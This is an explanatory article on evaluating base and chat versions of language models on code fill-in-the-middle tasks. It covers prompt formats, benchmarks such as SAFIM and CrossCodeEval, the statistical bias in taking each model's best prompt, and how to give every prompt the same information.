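# How to compare base and chat models fairly when their prompts differ

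## Base models, chat models and the task of filling a gap in code

Developers of large language models often release a model in two versions. The base model has learned to continue text. The chat model, which many papers call the instruct model, is the base model after further training to answer instructions in a conversation. Researchers, and companies choosing a model, often run both versions on one benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) to find out which does a job better or what the further training changed. But the two versions normally take different prompts (the text that goes into the model), and the score depends on the prompt as well as the model. The most direct evidence on this problem comes from the task of filling a gap in code, which is what a programming tool does when it suggests a line at the cursor.

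### How the two versions come about

Pretraining produces a base model. The developer splits a very large body of text and code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model so that at every position it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The finished model continues a document from its opening. It has no separate channel for requests. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says base models treat instructions "as text to complete rather than commands to execute". Given the prompt "Write a function that sorts a list", a base model may produce a second exercise, as if the line came from a worksheet.

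Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on instructions and example answers, followed by training on preferences. In the older recipe, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization drops the reward model and, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. The conversations in this training are normally formatted with a chat template, which uses role labels and special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. (A special token is a vocabulary entry that represents a boundary or a role rather than ordinary text.) A chat model's usual input is therefore a message in this template,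 while a base model's is a bare document.

Several post-trained models can come from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three for the open model OLMo 3 7B: one tuned for explicit reasoning, one tuned for conversation, and one trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning. Many base models have also been trained on instructions before post-training starts. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, and notes that its data often include text in instruction format. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now include such a stage. A "base" model may therefore handle a written request better than the textbook account implies. An evaluator should report the exact checkpoint (the saved copy of the model), not just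 whether it is called a base or chat model.

### Teaching a left-to-right model to fill gaps

A gap divides a file into the prefix before it, the suffix after it, and the missing middle that the model must supply. A left-to-right model is poorly suited to this task because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. In an ordinary file the suffix comes after the middle, so the model learns P(middle | prefix), the probability of the middle given the prefix alone.

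The standard remedy changes only the training data, not the model's design. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022), Bavarian, Jun and colleagues took a share of the training documents (half in their main runs), cut each at random into a prefix, middle and suffix, and moved the middle to the end. They put a special token before each piece so that the model could tell the pieces apart, and an end-of-text token after the last. The objective was still to predict the next token, but the middle now came after both the prefix and the suffix, so the model learned P(middle | prefix, suffix). Both the training method and the task are called fill-in-the-middle (FIM), and the special tokens are called FIM tokens.

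To use such a model, the user gives it the prefix and suffix, each marked by its token, and ends the prompt with the token that marks the start of the middle. The model then writes the middle and stops by producing the end-of-text token, which in training marked the place where the middle joined the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues report that when the model doesn't produce this token within a reasonable length, it is often having trouble connecting the two sides.

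They also tested whether the rearrangement made models worse at predicting ordinary left-to-right text. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without FIM data, on 100 billion tokens of code and, separately, on 100 billion tokens of natural language. The models trained with FIM data predicted left-to-right text as well as the others did. Fine-tuning a finished model to fill gaps took a good deal of extra computation to reach a similar level of skill.

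Many code models are trained with this method. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) lists CodeGemma, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen3-Coder among them. The details vary between developers. *Seed-Coder* (2025), for example, applied FIM at a rate of 0.5 in regular pretraining and 0.1 in a later phase, and placed the suffix before the prefix. FIM tokens are thus a convention specific to one developer's model. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) points out that models without FIM training do not recognise them.

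### One missing line, three prompts

The following Python function averages those numbers in a list that exceed a given floor:

```
def mean_above(values, floor):
    # mean of the values greater than floor
    kept = [v for v in values if v > floor]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

Take out the third line. The prefix is now the header and the comment, and the suffix is the return line. The simplest prompt is the prefix as plain left-to-right text:

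```
def mean_above(values, floor):
    # mean of the values greater than floor
```

A base model will readily continue this prompt, but nothing in it indicates that a suffix exists, and the name `kept` occurs only in the suffix. If the model writes a correct filter but stores the result as `selected`, the program will crash at the return line. The prompt also doesn't indicate where to stop, so the model may finish the function and start another.

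The FIM-token prompt contains both sides. Here a description in words stands in for each token, on a line of its own for legibility:

```
(token: the prefix follows)
def mean_above(values, floor):
    # mean of the values greater than floor
(token: the suffix follows)
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
(token: the middle follows)
```

The prompt now includes the name `kept` and marks the exact location of the gap, between the prefix and the suffix. But it contains no instruction to write code, leave out commentary or keep to a certain length. A FIM-trained model learned to do these things in training, while other models have not learned what the three tokens mean.

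For a chat model, the evaluator can put the same material into a written request. The chat template adds a marker before the message below to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's reply.

```
Below are the beginning and the end of a Python function.
The code between them is missing. Write only the missing code.
Do not repeat the code given here, and do not explain anything.

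Beginning:
def mean_above(values, floor):
    # mean of the values greater than floor

End:
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

This time the task and the ban on repetition are explicit, but the instructions don't specify whether the reply should start with four spaces of indentation, whether it should be inside a Markdown code block, or whether it should be one line or five. These details matter because a program that pastes the raw reply into the gap will produce a broken file if the indentation is wrong or the reply includes a stray sentence. Longer instructions can specify some of these details. For example, the written prompts in *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also ask for a code block and for indentation that matches the surrounding code.

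### Scoring the answer

Pass@1 is the share of problems whose first generated answer passes all the tests. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, which in a gap-filling task is the code the original programmer wrote. Edit similarity gives partial credit for closeness to the reference. It usually takes the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divides it by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from one.

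Suppose a model fills the gap above with `kept = [x for x in values if x > floor]`. The function works, so the completion passes under pass@1, but it fails exact match because three of its 39 characters, ignoring indentation, differ from the reference. Its edit similarity is 1 − 3/39, or about 92%.

The main benchmark for this task is SAFIM, short for Syntax-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*, using code that appeared on GitHub and Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between April 2022 and the start of 2023. It has 17,720 gaps, of which 9,901 are in Python, 4,999 in Java, 1,736 in C++ and 1,084 in C#. The missing piece is a block of statements in 8,781 of them, a control expression such as a loop condition in 8,629, and a call to a library function in 310. The benchmark includes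 a block or control expression only if replacing it with a dummy changed the outcome of the program's tests, so a model cannot score by writing code that has no effect. Running the tests scores the answers for 98.25% of the gaps; for the library calls, the scorer checks whether the answer is syntactically equivalent to the original. The paper's overall average gives the three categories equal weight, so the 310 library calls count for a third of it. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the best model in the paper, scores 69.0 on that average and 66.1 if every gap counts equally. The code is also old enough that recent models may have trained on it.

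### Where a difference in score can come from

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a base and a chat version, and two teams tested both on SAFIM. With every gap counted equally, the base model scored 69.7 with FIM tokens in both studies, but the chat model's scores varied much more. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, gave the chat model the same FIM-token prompt as the base model and measured 57.4. Zhang and colleagues gave it written instructions, and the best of three wordings scored 34.2. A search-and-replace prompt, which asks the model to copy the passage around the gap and then write its replacement, raised that to 50.6. (Zhang and colleagues' own averages, which weight four categories equally, are 70.0 for the base model, and 38.5 with instructions and 54.4 with search-and-replace for the chat model.) The same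 chat model thus trails the base model by 12, 19 or 35 points across the three prompts. The matching base-model scores suggest that the two teams' set-ups were otherwise close, but the teams may still have handled the chat model's output differently.

A difference like this can have four causes. One is the model's ability to work out the missing code from the surrounding code. Evaluators usually want to measure this ability, and post-training may well change it, but no score measures it alone.

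Familiarity with the format also matters, because a model tends to do better with a kind of prompt that was common in its training. Giving both models the same prompt can therefore favor one of them. FIM tokens suit a base model that saw them throughout pretraining, while its chat version has since trained on conversations. Chang and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model of the same family on growing amounts of public instruction data and tested the 12 resulting versions with FIM tokens. The base model had scored 48.0 on SAFIM. Three successive versions from the later stage of tuning scored 50.5, 37.4 and 48.2. An unstable response to the format, or untidy output, seems a more likely cause of the drop than the model losing its knowledge of code and then regaining it, although the scores alone cannot confirm this.

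Prompts can also differ in the information they contain. A model that sees only the prefix of `mean_above` faces a harder problem than one that also sees the name `kept`. A prompt can also contain the whole file but leave the gap's location unclear, whereas a FIM-token prompt always marks it. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the prefix, suffix and material from other files identical across their methods, and added a visible comment at the gap in the search-and-replace prompt.

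The last cause is output handling, meaning everything that happens between the model's reply and the score. In *From Output to Evaluation*, Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) gave the 32-billion-parameter chat model a short written instruction and tested it on the Python part of SAFIM. They scored its replies with and without trimming, which cuts surplus text before the tests run. Trimming raised the average score across the three categories from 10.2 to 30.2, and the score on control expressions from 1.7 to 25.3.

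## Choosing which prompt each model is judged on

A prompt policy is the rule that decides which prompt, or set of prompts, each model's score comes from. The five main policies are to give every model the same prompt, give each model the format it learned in training (its native prompt), take each model's best score from several prompts, average its scores over several prompts, or train every model briefly on the task before testing it. These policies measure different things and can rank the same models differently, so evaluators need to decide what they want to measure before choosing one.

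### Seven models on five prompts

In 2024 Gong and colleagues ran seven models on SAFIM's 8,781 missing blocks of statements, using up to five prompts per model. The models are long out of date, but the results show how several policies for choosing prompts affect one set of scores. The left-to-right prompt contained only the prefix. The PSM prompt gave the prefix, then the suffix, and left the model to write the middle, with FIM tokens marking the parts. The SPM prompt put the suffix first, so the model could continue directly from the prefix. Instructed prefix feeding showed the file with a placeholder in the gap, added a short instruction to complete the masked part, and then repeated the prefix for the model to continue. The one-shot prompt put one solved example before a PSM-style prompt.

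The table gives pass@1 in percent after trimming, with each model's best score in bold. Three models have no PSM score because they don't support FIM tokens.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | CodeGen-16B | InCoder-6B | CodeLlama-13B | CodeLlama-34B | StarCoder | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 23.2 | 24.6 | 18.1 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 29.3 | 41.6 |
| PSM | – | – | **25.2** | 10.2 | – | 44.0 | **60.8** |
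| SPM | 30.1 | **25.9** | 24.1 | **41.4** | **38.5** | **44.1** | 57.4 |
| Instructed prefix | 28.6 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 30.9 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 33.8 |
| One-shot | **31.2** | 0.4 | 23.2 | 16.1 | 19.6 | 42.4 | 59.9 |

InCoder's developers had earlier compared FIM-trained models under PSM with other models under instructed prefix feeding. With those prompts, InCoder-6B scores 25.2 on SAFIM and CodeGen-16B scores 15.2. But CodeGen-16B scores 25.9 under SPM, which the earlier comparison left out, so InCoder-6B trails by 0.7 points when each model gets its best prompt.

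CodeGen's 0.7-point lead is only about one standard error, so the experiment doesn't settle which model is better. The standard error of a pass rate p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how far the score would typically move if the benchmark had drawn a different set of similar problems. For a rate of about 25.5% on 8,781 problems, it is 0.47 points. For the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, it is √2 times as large, or 0.66 points. (The true standard error of the difference could be smaller, because both models answered the same problems, or larger, because the problems come from only 490 programming questions and so aren't independent.) The experiment does show that changing the prompt eliminated a ten-point lead, which was more than 16 standard errors.

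### The same prompt for every model

Giving every model the same prompt shows only which one does best on that exact input. This is what a company needs to know if its product has a fixed prompt and it wants to swap the model behind it. Using one prompt also takes little effort, is easy to reproduce, and keeps the evaluator from putting more work into one model's prompt than another's. Public leaderboards typically use the same prompt for every model, according to *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025).

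However, giving both models the same prompt can still favor one of them. InCoder-6B beats CodeLlama-13B by 25.2 to 10.2 under PSM but loses by 24.1 to 41.4 under SPM. Both models had FIM training and both prompts contain the same code, so an evaluator could have defended either choice. Earlier results wouldn't have helped, because CodeLlama had done worse with SPM than with PSM in its developers' tests on an older infilling benchmark.

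Rewording an instruction can also change a model's score and rank. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, wrote and checked thousands of paraphrases of the instructions for 39 tasks, nearly all of them language tasks, and tested instruction-tuned models on them. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" cut the average score of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

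Comparing a base model with its chat version makes the problem worse, because hardly any prompt is equally familiar to both. A shared prompt is still informative when the model expected to do worse with it wins. If a chat model wins with FIM tokens, or a base model wins with written instructions, unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the other model's lower score.

### Each model's native prompt

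The native-prompt policy is meant to measure how well each model does when people use it as its developer intended. The practical case for it is strong, because people don't deploy a base model behind a chat template or send a chat model raw text without a reason. The policy also removes much of the penalty for an unfamiliar format.

The weakness of native-prompt comparison is that someone has to decide what each model's native prompt is, and many models have none for the task. The InCoder paper in effect made this kind of comparison, and it went wrong with CodeGen, which has no infilling format of its own. The format the paper chose for CodeGen scores nearly eleven points lower than SPM on SAFIM.

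Chat models can also do worse with the prompt that seems most natural for them. They train on conversations, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder chat model did worse on SAFIM with written requests than with either search-and-replace or FIM tokens. The policy is therefore reliable only when the developer documents a prompt for this exact task. Otherwise, the evaluator has to try several prompts.

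### The best of several prompts

Taking each model's best score measures what the model can do after a reasonable effort to find a good prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this for people building one application, since they will choose a prompt to suit their model anyway. It is usually the most informative policy for comparing a base model with its chat version, because it assumes the least about which format suits each. The candidate prompts can differ between the two models.

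Searching for a better prompt for each model can change how the models rank. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* compared the fixed prompts of HELM, a public benchmark suite, with four other prompting methods, two of which search for better prompts automatically. Across six models and seven benchmarks, the four methods raised scores by 6% on average and changed the rankings on five of the benchmarks. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that optimizing the prompt for each model changed the rankings significantly, but each optimization ran only once, so some of those changes may be due to chance.

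This policy is particularly vulnerable to chance because the highest of several measured scores tends to be too high. If three prompts are equally good for a model, their measured scores will still differ a little by chance, and the policy will pick the highest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard errors above the true score. (For two prompts the figure is 0.56, and for five it is 1.16.) At a pass rate of 50%, where the standard error is largest, taking the best of three prompts adds about 0.3 points on all 17,720 SAFIM problems and about 2.4 points on the 310 library calls.

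The real bias is normally smaller than this. All the prompts run on the same problems, so an easy sample raises all their scores together without favoring any of them. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The bias is also smaller when one prompt is clearly better than the rest, because that prompt would win on almost any sample. CodeLlama-13B's 41.4 under SPM is nine points above its next-best score, so luck in the choice of prompt contributed almost nothing to it.

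If every model gets the same number of tries, the biases largely cancel. Unequal tries inflate the score of the model with more tries by a larger amount, and also give that model a better chance of finding a prompt that really suits it. The second advantage can be much bigger. Gong and colleagues report GPT-4's score on blocks, 42.1, from the one-shot prompt alone, while StarCoder's 44.1 was the best of five. One-shot was a sensible choice for GPT-4 because it was the best prompt for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5's scores ranged over eight points across prompts, so the two-point gap between GPT-4 and StarCoder is weak evidence about which was better at the task.

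Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the search-and-replace prompt, also gave their methods unequal numbers of tries. They reported the best score from three wordings of the written instructions, but used only one format each for base models with FIM tokens and chat models with search-and-replace. This favors written instructions, which still lost nearly every SAFIM comparison, so the main conclusion holds. The size of small gaps is less certain. On the library calls, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 74.2 with search-and-replace and 72.9 with written instructions, and taking the best of three tries can raise a score by as much as that 1.3-point difference.

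The evaluator should choose each model's prompt on problems that don't count toward the final score, then score only that prompt on the rest. This removes the bias from choosing a prompt that scored well by luck. The evaluator should also try the same number of prompts for each model, counting any tried informally before the experiment, so that no model benefits from a longer search.

Setting problems aside to choose a prompt leaves few for scoring when the benchmark is small. An evaluator can instead split the benchmark in two, choose the prompt on each half, score it on the other half, and average the two results. On SAFIM, the split should keep all the gaps from one programming question together, since otherwise solutions to the same question will appear in both halves. The problems used to choose the prompt must also be of the same kind as those used to score it, because the best prompt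 can vary with the kind of problem. CodeLlama-34B scored higher with SPM than with instructed prefix feeding on blocks of statements (38.5 to 35.4), but lower on library calls (47.7 to 56.5).

The list of candidate prompts should be final before anyone sees a test score. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an experiment on six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The experimenters could put any of the six in first place by choosing prompts that favored it.

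### Whether a good prompt for one model suits another

The evidence is mostly against finding a good prompt on one model and using it for all the others, though this would save a lot of work. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, on many datasets and identified the best and worst prompt template for each model on each dataset. The two models had the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets, and the same worst template on about 43%. With six or so templates per dataset, they would match by chance roughly one time in six. The models' best and worst templates therefore match more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for one model's best template to be a safe choice for the other.

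Sadrieh also found that, even for a single model, the template that is best overall is not best on every example. On average, a fixed ranking of the templates did not explain 54% of the variation that templates caused on individual examples.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes a larger test with 11 models and 400 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The experimenters optimized a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each model and then tried it on the others. The borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, but models gave the same answer as with their ordinary prompt about 90% of the time. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* summarizes earlier work which found that the best templates fail to carry over even between models from the same family. That matters for comparing a base model with its chat version,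 because the two are so closely related.

Chess puzzles give a more favorable result. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best prompt from each of seven models and applied it unchanged to other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One model's prompt helped all seven of the others, and it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro above its best score with prompts optimized for it. But the prompt that most improved its own model made five others worse. The researchers picked the prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, so luck probably inflates the gains on the original models more than those on the others.

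The disagreement may arise because a prompt can help in two ways. Advice on how to find a good chess move may help any model, but wording and layout help only if they fit the particular model's training. Prompts for filling a gap consist mostly of layout, so an evaluator should expect them to transfer poorly and search separately for each model. The same evidence counts against sharing a prompt that was developed by trial and error on one of the models being compared, since it gives that model an advantage.

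### The average over several prompts

The average score across prompts measures how well a model does when nobody has tuned the prompt for it. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that model developers should care about this, because their users will phrase the same request in many ways. The average also avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the highest-scoring prompt, and it penalizes a model that works well with only one phrasing. Comparing models by their averages can give a different result from comparing them on their best prompts. On one of the three benchmarks in that study, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based ones when each had its best instructions, but fell behind on average because they did badly on many paraphrases.

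A model's average score depends on which prompts are included. Over the four SAFIM prompts that all seven models took, InCoder-6B averages 19.4 and CodeGen-16B 16.5. Without the one-shot prompt, on which CodeGen scored 0.4, the averages are 18.1 and 21.9, which puts CodeGen ahead. Neither set of prompts is obviously the right one. Mizrahi and colleagues could argue that their paraphrases resembled requests that real users might write. But when a base model fills gaps in an editor, the editor's software builds the prompt in one fixed format, so there are no varied user phrasings to average over. We learn little about a model from its average over formats that no one would use with it. Averaging over prompts makes most sense for comparing one chat model with another, or for measuring how much a chat model's score depends on wording.

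### Training every model on the task first

The last policy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them, which aims to make the models equally prepared instead of finding a fair prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) propose this because, they argue, one family of models can look better than another simply by having trained on more material resembling the test.

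Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and 61 base and instruction-tuned models with at most 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training questions for five passes at each of three learning rates, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and scored it on the test questions. They then measured how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

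Extra training before the test can greatly narrow the gap in rank between base and chat versions of the same model. On NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions to which the model writes its own answer, the paper ranked the base version of Gemma 2 9B 1st without extra training and its instruction-tuned version 17th. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 14B ranked 2nd and 24th. After training, the two Gemma models ranked 1st and 2nd, and the two Qwen models 3rd and 4th. Differences in knowledge are unlikely to explain gaps that a short course of training can close. Much of the gap probably came from the form of the answers.

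The training itself may push the models into a common order. The researchers respond to this concern using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78), which suggests that the order already existed. For instruction-tuned models the agreement was only 0.51, so this response is weaker for them and for comparisons between the two kinds.

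Incentives are another reason for the evaluator to tune every model before testing. Under ordinary testing, a developer can climb a leaderboard by preparing a model for the benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats this as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. If the evaluator tunes every model first, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by their underlying quality.

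The main objection to training models before testing them is that it measures how well they adapt to new data, rather than how well they work immediately. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) explains this distinction. Someone choosing a model to use tomorrow needs the results of direct testing. Training first can also be impractical. The study involved about 4,400 training runs, many benchmarks (including SAFIM) have no training set, and some companies don't let outsiders easily fine-tune their models.

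The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of prompt. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. It first uses reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format, then on the benchmark's own questions, treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct. Accuracy varied by less than one point depending on the example.

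When Wang and Heckel gave this treatment to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that others had fine-tuned for reasoning, an average gap of 27 points nearly disappeared. They conclude that many of the reported gains from fine-tuning reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. That may be right, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The 27-point gap comes from scores in earlier papers, not from a fresh test of all the models under one set-up. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is also close to the training that some of the fine-tuned versions had already received, so it may have taught the base model the same skill instead of revealing one it already had, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Training both models first could therefore erase the effect of post-training that an evaluator wants to measure.

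## Giving every model the same context and the same location of the gap

Giving each model its own prompt is fair only if the prompts contain the same information about the problem. Chang and colleagues guaranteed this by using the same FIM-token prompt for every model, but an evaluator who uses different formats has to check that the information matches.

### Listing what each prompt reveals

The check should use the final text that goes into each model, after the software has shortened long files and added any chat template, because those steps can add or remove information. For a few problems, the evaluator prints this text in every format and notes what it reveals about the prefix, the suffix, other files, the position of the gap, the indentation, the expected length and the kind of answer. The table does this for three prompts from Zhang and colleagues, using the plainest of their three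 wordings for the written instructions.

| What the prompt reveals | FIM tokens | Written instructions | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix and suffix | Both | Both | Both, as one file |
| Other files | Same excerpts | Same excerpts | Same excerpts |
| Position of the gap | Exact, to the character | Between two labeled sections | A comment in the file |
| Indentation | Only what the code shows | An instruction to match the code | Only what the code shows |
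| Expected length | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing direct, but edits must stay within a ten-line window |
| Kind of answer | Nothing (learned in training) | Only the missing code, in a code block | A copied passage, then its replacement |

Where the lists differ, the evaluator adds the missing item to one prompt or removes it from the other. Adding is better if a real user would have the information. For example, the instruction about indentation could go into the search-and-replace prompt too. If the item reveals something about the reference answer, as "write exactly one line" does, removing it is better. A FIM-token prompt has no place for instructions, but the evaluator can put them in a code comment at the end of the prefix, as long as the other prompts contain the same comment.

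Differences in whitespace and examples are easy to miss. If the gap in `mean_above` begins after the four spaces of indentation, the FIM-token prompt ends its prefix with those spaces. A program that builds the written request may strip them, so that only the FIM-token prompt shows that the indentation is already there. A solved example, like the one in SAFIM's one-shot prompt, also shows what kind of answer is expected and roughly how long it should be. If one format includes an example, the others should include the same one.

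Adding code from other files to the prompt can change a model's score more than switching to another model does. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CrossCodeEval*, collected about 10,000 unfinished statements from about 1,000 code repositories that each need a name defined in another file. They searched the repository for excerpts similar to the last ten lines before the cursor and put the best five in the prompt. On the Python problems, this raised the exact-match score of StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter code model, from 8.8% to 15.7%, and that of GPT-3.5-turbo from 4.9% to 10.8%. To estimate an upper limit, they then included the correct answer in the search query. GPT-3.5-turbo rose to 15.7%, matching StarCoder's score with the ordinary search. An evaluator should therefore choose the excerpts once for each problem, without using the answer, and paste the same text into every prompt.

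The expected length is useful information as well. *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to fill gaps in damaged Ancient Greek texts and tested it on the same gaps with and without a hint about their length. Its average accuracy, with equal weight for each gap length from 1 to 20 characters, was 43.2% with the exact length and 33.2% with no hint. On a sample of 200 gaps, the chat model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15.1% with the exact length and 10.2% without it. The specialized model scored 36.6% on that sample without a hint, so it beat the chat models even when only they had the length. A result like this is convincing because the models that lost had more information.

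Hints about the answer can also come from the scoring program. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that two common benchmarks cut each output to the number of lines in the reference answer, and that SAFIM cuts it once the output contains the right kind of program structure. Every model gets this help, but some gain more from it. On SAFIM, cutting the output raised the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model by 5.2 points and that of the 6.7-billion version by 1.8. The list for each format should therefore include any help the scoring program gives.

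When two formats can't be made to match on an item, the evaluator can measure how much that item affects the results by running one model with and without it. Bavarian and colleagues did this for the suffix by comparing how well models predicted the same missing passages from the prefix alone and from the prefix and suffix together. If the models split text into different tokens, log probabilities should be averaged per character, because a model that uses fewer, longer tokens has fewer predictions to average over. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* uses exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of each token in the correct answer and n is the number of characters in it. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the evaluator can compare pass rates instead.

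### What a gap marker conveys

A search-and-replace prompt shows the file as one piece, so Zhang and colleagues marked the gap with a comment. In `mean_above` it would look like this:

```
def mean_above(values, floor):
    # mean of the values greater than floor
    /* MIDDLE CODE TO COMPLETE */
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

They reasoned that FIM tokens and written instructions already imply where the gap is, so the marker gives search-and-replace the same information. This is a sensible control, because search-and-replace would have been at a disadvantage without the marker, but a marker isn't quite equivalent to FIM tokens.

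FIM tokens locate the gap more precisely than the marker does because they separate the prefix from the suffix at an exact character. CrossCodeEval's gaps often begin partway through a line. In one C# example from the search-and-replace paper, the code breaks off after `public Dictionary<string,` and the marker is on the next line. The marker alone doesn't show whether the answer should continue the broken line or start a new one. It is also written as a C-style comment, which isn't valid in Python.

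On the other hand, the marker is in plain English, so a model can understand it without FIM training. But the model has to copy the marker into the search part of its reply, so the score partly measures how carefully the model copies. Google's Gemini models often left the marker out or failed to copy the passage exactly. On CrossCodeEval, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an exact match of 6.8% with search-and-replace and 43.8% with written instructions.

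Zhang and colleagues report no runs with the marker missing or in the wrong place, so they didn't test its effect. Their closest experiment varied the size of the region the model could edit, from 5 to 30 lines, and retrained the model for each size. Exact match on CrossCodeEval stayed between 54.9% and 57.6%. This shows that the size of the region matters little, but it doesn't show how the model finds the gap.

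An ablation, which changes only one component, could show whether the marker's presence and position affect a chat model's score. The same model would answer the same problems under three conditions: with the marker at the gap, with no marker, and with the marker in the wrong place. When there is no marker, the evaluator would also have to delete the instruction that the search passage must contain it. The scorer should apply the model's edit to the file and run the program's tests, because a scorer that uses the marker to find the answer would treat the conditions differently.

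The ablation also needs enough problems where the program still runs with the code removed, and separate results for them. For example, if `count += 1` is removed from a longer loop, a model without the marker would have to find the omission by working out what the program should do. Other gaps are easier to find. Removing the condition from an `if` statement leaves a syntax error, and removing a definition leaves an undefined name, as with `kept` above. On problems like these, a model may do just as well without the marker.

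For the third condition, the evaluator should move the marker by a known distance, say 1, 5 or 20 lines, to another place where a statement could go. The distance matters because a slightly wrong hint can still help. In the experiment on Greek texts, accuracy was 36.4% when every length hint was wrong, which was better than with no hint, presumably because many of the wrong lengths were close to the right ones. The evaluator can misplace the gap in a FIM-token prompt by the same distance by moving lines from the end of the prefix to the start of the suffix. The results would need careful interpretation because a chat model can ignore a misplaced marker and edit the right line, whereas a FIM-token answer always goes where the tokens put it.

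Adding the marker to the other two formats would directly test Zhang and colleagues' reasoning. If FIM tokens and written instructions already make the location clear, a marker at the end of the prefix should hardly change the scores. If the score with written instructions rises, the labels had not made the location fully clear, and the original comparison gave search-and-replace an advantage.

### How much of the file to show

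When a file is too long for the prompt, the software has to cut it, and studies cut to very different lengths. CrossCodeEval is a good example. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) and *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), each written by a code model's developers, also report results on it.

| Study | Maximum total tokens | Maximum from other files | Maximum output |
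|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192, depending on the model | 512 | 50 |
| *DeepSeek-Coder* | 2,048 | 512 | 50 |
| *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* | 16,000 (8,000 for StarCoderBase) | 12,800 | 50 |
| *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* | 8,192 | 2,048 | 50 |

Scores from different rows aren't comparable, because one study allowed up to 25 times as much code from other files as another. The limits can also differ within a study. In the StarCoder 2 report, StarCoderBase could take only half as much text as its competitors, and its total limit was smaller than their allowance for code from other files. The unequal limits in the original CrossCodeEval study probably mattered less, because the average prompt had under 1,000 tokens before the excerpts were added.

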